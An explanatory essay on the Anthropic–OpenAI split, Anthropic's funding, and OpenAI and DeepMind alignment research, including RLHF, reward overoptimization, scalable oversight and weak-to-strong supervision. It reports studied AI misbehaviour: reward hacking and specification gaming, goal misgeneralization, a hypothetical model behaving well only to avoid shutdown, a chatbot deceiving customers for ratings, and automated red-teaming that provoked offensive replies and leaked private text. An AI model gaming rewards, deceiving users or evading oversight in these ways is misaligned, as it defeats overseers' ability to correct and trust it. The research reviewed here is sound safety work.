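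Roose found five people who knew of the scheme, which they called the "Countries Plan". He also obtained a December 2017 email in which Amodei told Brockman, Sutskever and others that the plan would intensify an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the organization had briefly considered becoming an international project, but denied that it had ever considered selling AGI to any country. The email is better evidence than anyone's recollection because Amodei wrote it three years before he left. It shows that he took the proposal seriously, but not necessarily that his colleagues had decided on it.

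Microsoft's investment in 2019 solved OpenAI's money problem but started another dispute. OpenAI's Charter promised to help a rival that was close to building AGI, and Amodei thought the most likely way to do this was for the rival to acquire OpenAI. He therefore insisted that Microsoft have no veto over an acquisition. Altman reportedly told him that Microsoft would not agree. A veto would make the promise worth much less, since OpenAI might be unable to keep it when a rival came close to AGI.

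Hao describes a problem with consultation as well as money. Her sources felt that Altman had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting those who disagreed believe they still had a say. Several of them, including Dario Amodei, took their concerns about him to individual board members.

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the founders had not left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation. He pointed out that he had been involved in commercialising GPT-3, and said the question was how to do it. By then Anthropic had products and large investors of its own, which gave him a reason to deny it, but his account fits a memo he circulated in his last weeks at OpenAI. According to To Vima, the memo contrasted "market companies", which improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal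 with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Amodei evidently wanted some commerce, but less than OpenAI was heading for.

### Power and credit

The *Journal* also describes a good deal of ordinary office politics. When OpenAI's language models began to look promising, Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei refused, and Daniela, who co-led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than accept him. Dario then told a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford.

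Dario Amodei also felt that he got too little recognition. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had, and angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted Amodei to vice president of research in 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would get the same public-relations treatment as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. By March 2020 the executives were on such bad terms that Altman had them write reviews of one another, which led to another fight.

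Altman went to Dario Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay. To Vima reports that Amodei's conditions were reporting directly to the board and not having to work with Brockman. Hao accepts that Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but concludes that the split was also about power. In her view, Amodei wanted more control over AI to develop it according to his own values.

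### What the evidence can separate

There is strong evidence that the founders opposed neither building larger models nor commerce in itself. They had built the largest model and soon set out to build more. They also took investors' money within months, and Amodei's own memo allowed for a quarter of the work to be commercial.

Safety is much harder to separate from distrust and the wish for control. Anyone who believes that AGI could be catastrophic and that the head of the company is dishonest has a safety reason to want more power. Amodei's conditions for staying included direct access to the board, which would have let him raise a safety problem without going through Altman but would also have been a promotion. A demand for something like a fixed delay before each release or a veto for the safety team would have been better evidence of his motives, but no published account mentions one.

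Four of the Reflection team's seven members stayed at OpenAI for at least another 20 months. The team would have had the strongest reason to leave for Anthropic if the main complaint had been that nobody could do alignment research at OpenAI. People who had worked closely with Dario Amodei on GPT-3 and scaling laws left with him in larger numbers. This suggests that personal trust strongly influenced who left, more than the prospects for technical alignment research did. Seven people are a very small sample, though, and some of them may simply have preferred their current projects.

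People gave these accounts while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. The *Journal* reports that Anthropic had an internal strategy to present itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei therefore had a commercial reason to describe the split as one of principle, and people at OpenAI had reason to describe it as a clash of egos. The 2017 email and the 2020 memo were written without that motive. Both concern how AGI should be developed and who should benefit, which is some reason to think the disagreement over principles was real, even if there were also personal grudges.

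### OpenAI's teams after the split

The largest direct loss was in interpretability research, most of which stopped at OpenAI when Olah left. The policy team lost its director and at least two researchers. Christiano announced his own departure in early 2021, and one reader of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research was left. Another answered that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead the alignment team. Leike came from DeepMind and knew the work well. He, Christiano, Brown, Dario Amodei and others had written the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF.

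Under Leike, alignment research grew to roughly 30 people, by Hilton's count in August 2022. OpenAI's policy team also hired people concerned about long-term risk, including Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo. In headcount, OpenAI had replaced its losses within two years, except in interpretability.

Before the split, Daniela Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and the company's vice president of research had once led the safety team. In its announcement, OpenAI named no successor to Daniela Amodei. It made Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role". OpenAI said this would better integrate research, product and safety. The change may well have helped safety researchers get their methods into products. But it also made the same executive responsible for both safety and product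 launches, so any conflict between the two would be partly hers to resolve.

OpenAI's board also changed in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, who had long worried about AI risk, left that year. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET with similar concerns, joined.

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic's early investors were mostly individuals who shared its founders' worries about AI, but by the end of 2023 the company depended on Amazon and Google for funding.

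| Date | Main investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt | $124 million |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead) | $580 million |
| Around the end of 2022 | Google | About $300 million |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital (lead), Google, Salesforce | $450 million |
| August 2023 | SK Telecom | $100 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion, with $1.25 billion at first |
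| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion, with $500 million at first |

Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Moskovitz had both given money to AI safety for years. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. Most of the money in the round he led came from him and his associates. Anthropic had already received it when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the stake to repay creditors.

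These sums add up to about $7.5 billion in cash and promises, more than four-fifths of it from Amazon and Google. Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider, so Anthropic would spend some of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud services, much as OpenAI did with Microsoft. Google's parent company, which already owned DeepMind, now had a stake in Anthropic too.

The founders had reason to expect this. If performance rises predictably with computing power, each new frontier model costs far more than the last. One of those who left told Hao that this was why they had to go quickly or not at all, saying "we're on a clock". In April 2023 *TechCrunch* described an investor pitch in which Anthropic proposed building a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months, about eight times its first funding round. Tallinn could back a research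 group out of concern for humanity, but few investors would provide money on this larger scale without expecting a return.

This is the basis of the objection that Anthropic recreated the pressure its founders had left behind. Hao also argues that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI only in style, since it pursued scale just as relentlessly and was just as secretive. Anthropic even lacked one of OpenAI's formal safeguards, a cap on investors' returns, although from 2023 a separate trust was to gain the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic answered that it needed the money because it could not do useful safety research without frontier models.

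Anthropic's conduct up to 2023 gives some support to both sides. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already on the market. That restraint was costly for a company seeking investors. Once Anthropic began selling, it looked for customers and capital in much the same places as OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei has since admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

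## OpenAI's published alignment research

Most of OpenAI's alignment papers from 2020 to 2023 were about how people can supervise a language model. The early papers used human judgements of short texts, and later ones moved on to books, web research and mathematics, which are slow or hard for people to check. Published experiments are better evidence of what the teams achieved than staff counts or recollections because outsiders can test the methods and numbers, although the researchers chose what to publish.

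### How RLHF works

OpenAI's Reflection team worked out the main method for language models on a modest task, summarising Reddit posts. A model for this task would usually have been trained to imitate human-written summaries, but it would then learn from the bad summaries as well as the good ones, and training would penalise an invented fact no more than an odd choice of synonym. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with imitation and then added three steps.

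The team first had contractors read a post and two summaries and pick the better summary. It released about 65,000 of these comparisons. Contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

The second step was to train a reward model, which reads a post and a summary and gives the summary a score. For a post x, a summary w that the person chose and a summary l that the person rejected, training tries to reduce this loss:

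loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here r is the score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training shifts the scores more than it would have for A.

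The third step was reinforcement learning. The summarising model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring summaries more likely. The danger is that the model drifts towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that it had started with:

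R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the current model writes summary y for post x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Say β is 0.1. A summary that scores 2.0, and that the current model is 20 times as likely to write as the original was, loses 0.3 and ends up with 1.7. A summary that scores 2.5 but has become 22,000 times as likely loses 1.0 and ends up with 1.5, so training favours the first one. The average of this log ratio over the current model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved.

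Contractors preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model about ten times as large. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, contractors still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time.

The method took thousands of hours of labelling, so Stiennon and colleagues could not test whether the same effort spent on writing good example summaries would have worked as well. The team tested this a year later on passages from books. Comparisons and examples were about equally useful at first, but beyond roughly 10,000 examples, comparisons helped more, and people produced them three times as fast as examples. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still used the Reddit task as a benchmark to compare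 a new algorithm with PPO.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same steps to nearly anything customers asked of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to another 33,000. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which made comparisons faster to collect because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings.

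The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The preference was stronger when the models were the same size. Contractors chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with well-chosen examples. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training, and contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. But the experiment measured the preferences of a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors, who had to guess what each customer wanted.

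InstructGPT also took little computing to make. Reinforcement learning on the largest version used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, putting more resources into alignment was more worthwhile than training larger models. The method used little computing yet pleased users more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, which also helps explain why Hilton's critic counted InstructGPT as capabilities research.

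The evidence on truthfulness and harm was more mixed. When an answer was supposed to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it had no advantage without that instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. It was also no less biased. The team had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when they could lead to harm.

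RLHF also made the model worse at some things, a cost that researchers call an *alignment tax*. Scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use unaligned models. Their remedy was to keep some of GPT-3's original next-word training going during reinforcement learning, so that the whole objective became:

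E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

E means an average, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets the weight given to that text. Including this text in training removed most of the performance losses and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen RLHF fail when they optimized hard against an early reward model. Its scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

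Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project play the part of the human and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized a language model against one of these, and tracked the gold reward. They did this with reinforcement learning and also with *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

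- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β the damage from the reward model's mistakes (this β is not the penalty in the RLHF formula). Take α = 1 and β = 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold reward climbs to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and then declines. The smaller reward model's own score goes on rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice.

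Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimization, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In this experiment, the KL penalty, RLHF's main protection, helped no more than stopping training early would have, but the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

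The experiment leaves out another source of error, mistakes by the people giving feedback. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, people had rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when it only appeared to do so from the camera's angle. The gold reward model's scores could not be wrong in this way, because the experiment defined them as correct.

Later work has confirmed and extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how much the amount of human feedback matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons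 and K is the KL divergence, and proved in a simplified model that no method can beat this rate. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

### Helping people judge

RLHF depends on people being able to judge which of two answers is better. In its next papers, OpenAI looked for ways to help them when a task was too long or too specialised to judge unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight.

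*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) split book summarisation into smaller tasks, because a person may need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. A GPT-3 model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, a person only had to compare a summary with the short text it summarised. Collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

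To test the system, two contractors read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they tended to read like lists of events. Some errors came from the method itself. When a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal because it could see only that passage. Mystery novels are harder still, because an early detail may matter only once the ending is known. Training on the upper levels of the process didn't improve the results, which is discouraging because human readers most need help at those levels.

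In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues tried to make a model's factual claims easier to check. Their version of GPT-3 searched the web with Microsoft's Bing, followed links and quoted passages as references. A contractor could then check whether the quotations supported the answer, which is much easier than researching the question from scratch. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

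Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Training rewarded supporting quotations that contractors found convincing, even if they gave a one-sided picture of the evidence. Nakano and colleagues suggested that models could instead find evidence for and against each claim.

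The WebGPT paper also discussed the danger of giving a model access to the internet. WebGPT could not fill in forms, so it could not, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a source for itself. The paper rated the risk as very low but called for developers to meet a higher standard of proof as models improved. Hilton's critic was more worried that WebGPT would encourage others to connect stronger models to the web. One person replied that an AI capable of causing a disaster with internet access could probably cause one without it, so keeping models offline would give a false sense of security.

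*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes a model that points out flaws in an answer before a person judges it. Contractors who saw these critiques reported more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, and they rated the answers lower. This is good evidence that a model can point out flaws people miss. It doesn't show that people can spot a misleading critique, which would matter more if the model were more capable than they were.

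### The August 2022 plan

In August 2022 OpenAI explained how this research was meant to fit together. It would train AI systems with human feedback, then train them to help people give feedback, and finally train them to do alignment research. OpenAI said nobody had a method that would keep working however capable AI became. It wanted to build a system that was better than people at alignment research and could help align its successors, rather than look for such a method directly. People would review the system's work, since judging research is usually easier than producing it. OpenAI hoped this system could be narrower than AGI and therefore easier to align, but conceded that even the least capable useful one might already be too dangerous.

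One objection was that an AI able to speed up alignment research could also speed up capabilities research. OpenAI already had far more researchers on capabilities than on alignment, and it had competitors. One critic thought that OpenAI had explained how it would build an assistant, but not how it would decide when a stronger one was safe or how it would slow capabilities research if necessary. Jan Leike, defending the plan, wrote that the burden of proof should always be on showing that a new system is aligned. The critic agreed but wanted to know who would enforce this. Leike also wrote that an automated researcher's most urgent task would be to align its successor. He expected AI to help alignment research more than ordinary machine learning research, because alignment researchers still needed to work out their basic concepts.

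The other main dispute was over the value of experiments. OpenAI's approach was to align current models, see what failed and improve the methods. One of Hilton's readers objected that early tests would miss the worst failures until it was too late, for example if a system learned to behave well while people were watching. RLHF might make this worse by rewarding behaviour that hides problems from people. Another reader doubted that a lack of evidence was the main difficulty, since researchers would probably see some signs of power-seeking in time, and they could see an AI misbehave and still not know how to fix it.

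One side argued that engineers could develop trains by tinkering but needed good theory for rockets, because each failed launch cost so much. The other side replied that the first Moon landing came after many attempts at something similar, so what matters is how closely today's models resemble dangerous ones. Hilton thought the two sides mostly disagreed about such predictions. He believed OpenAI's leaders expected AI to advance more gradually than their critics did, and would change their minds if clear evidence went against them.

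A reader pointed out that nobody at OpenAI had publicly explained why human feedback, even with AI assistance, should be enough to train a system that could safely do alignment research. The published experiments didn't answer this. They showed that people could judge summaries and answers with cited sources when given some help, but a flawed alignment proposal could be far more persuasive than a flawed summary. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a system optimized to write proposals that reviewers like may eventually get better at pleasing them than at solving the problem.

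### Checking each step

OpenAI's later papers tested parts of the plan. If reviewers can't tell whether a long argument is right, they may still be able to check it one step at a time. *Outcome supervision*, which looks only at the result, would reward a maths solution that reaches the right answer because two errors cancel out, while *process supervision* would mark the faulty steps. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, and a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct given the steps before it.

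*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) directly compares process supervision with outcome supervision, as DeepMind had done the year before. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained one group of reward models on its judgements of every step (process supervision), a second on its judgements of whole solutions, and a third only on whether the final answer was right. Process supervision outperformed both alternatives at every amount of data, though it was unclear which of the two made the fairer comparison. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), the full-scale process-supervised version reached 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

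Later researchers kept the idea but changed how they got the labels. Human experts had marked each step in OpenAI's data, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as costly and hard to scale. One alternative is to have a model continue many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard datasets, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better on these problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) accepts that step-level labels make reward models more reliable, but argues that systems can still game a learned judge of steps, and uses fixed programs to check them instead. The finding in mathematics has held up, but trained checkers have not proved to be a general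 solution to oversight.

### Using GPT-4 to explain neurons

In May 2023 OpenAI tried using an AI to do a piece of alignment research. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons, the small units inside a neural network, in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read text marked with how strongly a neuron had responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation such as "fires when referring to movies". It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to other text. The explanation scored higher the closer these predictions were to the real responses.

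GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons, which would have been an enormous job for people. But only about 1,000 explanations, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and the method worked less well on larger models, which researchers most need to understand.

Even the good scores proved unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether a neuron responds to all the text that fits its explanation and to no other text, and whether changing the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts described. OpenAI had shown that AI could explain neurons quickly and on a large scale,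 but had not shown that it could explain them well.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

In December 2023, the new Superalignment team published the last of these papers, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody could yet study people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, so the team studied a weak model supervising a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They hoped the larger model would draw on the abilities it already had instead of copying the mistakes.

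They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 missing points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

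| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, weakest supervisor and GPT-4 | About 25% | Rewarding confident disagreement with the supervisor raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on unlabelled text, though a large gap remained |

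Student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Results were worst on predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its existing form would probably work poorly for superhuman models. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors, similar to what happens when a reward model is over-optimized.

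The experiment may have been too easy in some respects. GPT-4's training data included a lot of text by people competent at these tasks, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A future model might also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later proved, under certain assumptions, that a student can outperform its teacher, which agrees with the experiment's results. It traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to training the student for too long on the teacher's labels. If that applies to human teachers, people would still need help to judge well, even when supervising a model that knows more than they do.

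## DeepMind's published safety research

DeepMind's safety teams had no single agenda and pursued several lines of research at once, whereas OpenAI's alignment papers mostly built on one another. Between 2020 and 2023, DeepMind's teams published a catalogue of systems exploiting badly specified goals, a chatbot trained to follow rules, a mathematical definition of an agent, and a study of how a large model chooses the letter of its answer in a multiple-choice test. In 2023, DeepMind researchers also led a paper on testing models for extreme risks.

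Some researchers worked on several of these subjects. Ramana Kumar co-wrote papers on specification gaming, wrong goals, mathematical reasoning and the definition of an agent. Geoffrey Irving worked on language models, red teaming, mathematical reasoning and interpretability. Team members also wrote a lot outside formal papers. Victoria Krakovna, under the name Vika, posted a collection called *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). It has 12 entries from May 2022 to March 2023, most of them about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent it.

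### Faulty rewards and wrong goals

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., April 2020) described about 60 cases of AI systems that did what their designers literally asked for but not what the designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Shane Legg was a co-author, as was Jan Leike, who had not yet moved to OpenAI.

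Someone testing a learning algorithm might welcome the flipped block, since the algorithm found an unexpected way to score. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, which surprised Go experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues had no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. They also pointed out that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a small mistake in the reward can matter more as AI improves.

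Some loopholes come from attempts to help the system learn. In the game Coast Runners, designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the way. The boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Designers can avoid this particular problem by making the extra reward equal to a change in progress:

extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

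Here Φ measures how far along the course the boat is, and the formula omits any discount for later rewards. Moving from 40 to 45 earns 5 points and drifting back to 40 loses 5, so going in a circle earns nothing overall. This works for a racetrack, but few real tasks have such a convenient measure of progress.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues studied an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for a correct visit and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often visited the spheres, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

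The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe its own reward and was accumulating penalties. It steered skilfully around the obstacles but scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It had never been rewarded for following as such, but during training, following the partner had led to the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order, so both goals earned the same reward.

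Unlike the Lego arm, which had the wrong reward, this agent learned the wrong goal from the right reward. Shah and colleagues also distinguished this from ordinary incompetence, as when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the edge of the map, doing little harm. They used the term *goal misgeneralization* only when a system could do the intended task with little further training but competently did something else. By their definition, a system can have a goal without wanting anything or representing the goal internally.

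They found the same pattern in quite different systems. In a simple grid game, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, did much better. The researchers also gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which it had to ask for each value before answering. When then given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

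More varied training fixed the problem in the grid game, but using it as a general remedy would require designers to foresee every relevant change in the world, and some things, such as the absence of a pandemic, may stay the same throughout training. A more serious possibility is a capable system that behaves well only because it knows people would otherwise shut it down. It would get the same training score as a system with the intended goal. Shah and colleagues suggested interpretability and AI-assisted oversight as ways to tell the two apart, since both might reveal that a system "knows" it is doing something its designers don't want.

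Their evidence shows that the failure can happen, but gives little indication of how often. They had designed many of the examples to produce it, and they weren't sure whether one of the examples from a real product counted. InstructGPT had offered tips on shoplifting, perhaps because it had learned to be informative even when the information was harmful, or perhaps because OpenAI's contractors had rewarded such answers. Even so, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats specification gaming (under the name goal misspecification) and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways in which training by reward may produce an agent with the wrong aims.

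### Deception, red teaming and Sparrow

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues tried to define deception for a system that may have no intentions, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. A system deceives a person if its message, or the lack of an expected one, leads the person to act as if something false were true, and that response benefits the system. The benefit can be a higher reward. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on customer ratings, and the chatbot falsely tells a customer that a refund is coming. If the customer gives it five stars in response, that counts as deception, even if the chatbot has no concept of lying. If the false statement had earned it nothing, it would count as an error.

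The distinction is useful because designers can change what a system gains from a falsehood more easily than they can eliminate every mistake. Manipulation was harder to define. Kenton and colleagues defined it as influence that benefits the system and works by bypassing a person's reasoning, putting them in a faulty state of mind or pressuring them. They acknowledged that this could cover a joke or a plot twist, but preferred a definition that was too broad to one that was too narrow.

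Kenton and colleagues considered debate between AI systems as one remedy, which depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. Debate is attractive in theory because of the problems it could solve. If the human judge can only do calculations that take a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, ordinary reinforcement learning can solve problems in the class NP, roughly those whose answers are quick to check. Debate can in principle solve those in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is thought to be much larger. The researchers noted that systems trained to win debates may become better at deceiving people, but thought debate was probably still worth having.

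*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find a chatbot's faults before its users do. People can write only so many test questions, so the researchers had Gopher write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, then judged whether each reply was offensive.

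"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (2022) used one language model to write questions that might provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. Given a prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone, the model generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward questions that provoked offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, made the questions more varied but less effective. At one setting, they were about as varied and as provocative as questions people were paid to write.

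The method also found faults that a person might not think to look for. The chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details, and it repeated private text from its training data. It was also more likely to be offensive if it had already been offensive earlier in the conversation. However, the method would miss any fault that the judging model couldn't detect, however many questions the researchers generated. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using it alongside human testers. The two approaches seemed to find different faults, since 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple prompt.

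Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind introduced in September 2022, combined several of these ideas. It could search Google and quote what it found, much as OpenAI's WebGPT used Bing. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) explains how the researchers trained it with two kinds of human feedback. Paid participants compared several answers to the same question, some with evidence and some without, and chose the best. In other conversations, participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking one of 23 rules, including rules against making threats, giving harmful advice and claiming to be a person, and then judged whether it had.

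DeepMind used people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, and their judgments of whether an answer broke a rule to train a second model that estimated the same thing. It then used both models in reinforcement learning. Judging one rule at a time is easier than the task InstructGPT's contractors faced, and it shows developers which rule a model is breaking.

Participants judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time when they asked factual questions. When they tried to make it break its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time, roughly a third as often as with the original dialogue model. A plausible answer with a supporting quotation can still be false, and DeepMind acknowledged that Sparrow sometimes made up facts. The 8% figure comes from study participants writing in English, and more determined attackers would probably have succeeded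 more often. Even at that rate, a chatbot with millions of users would break its rules very often.

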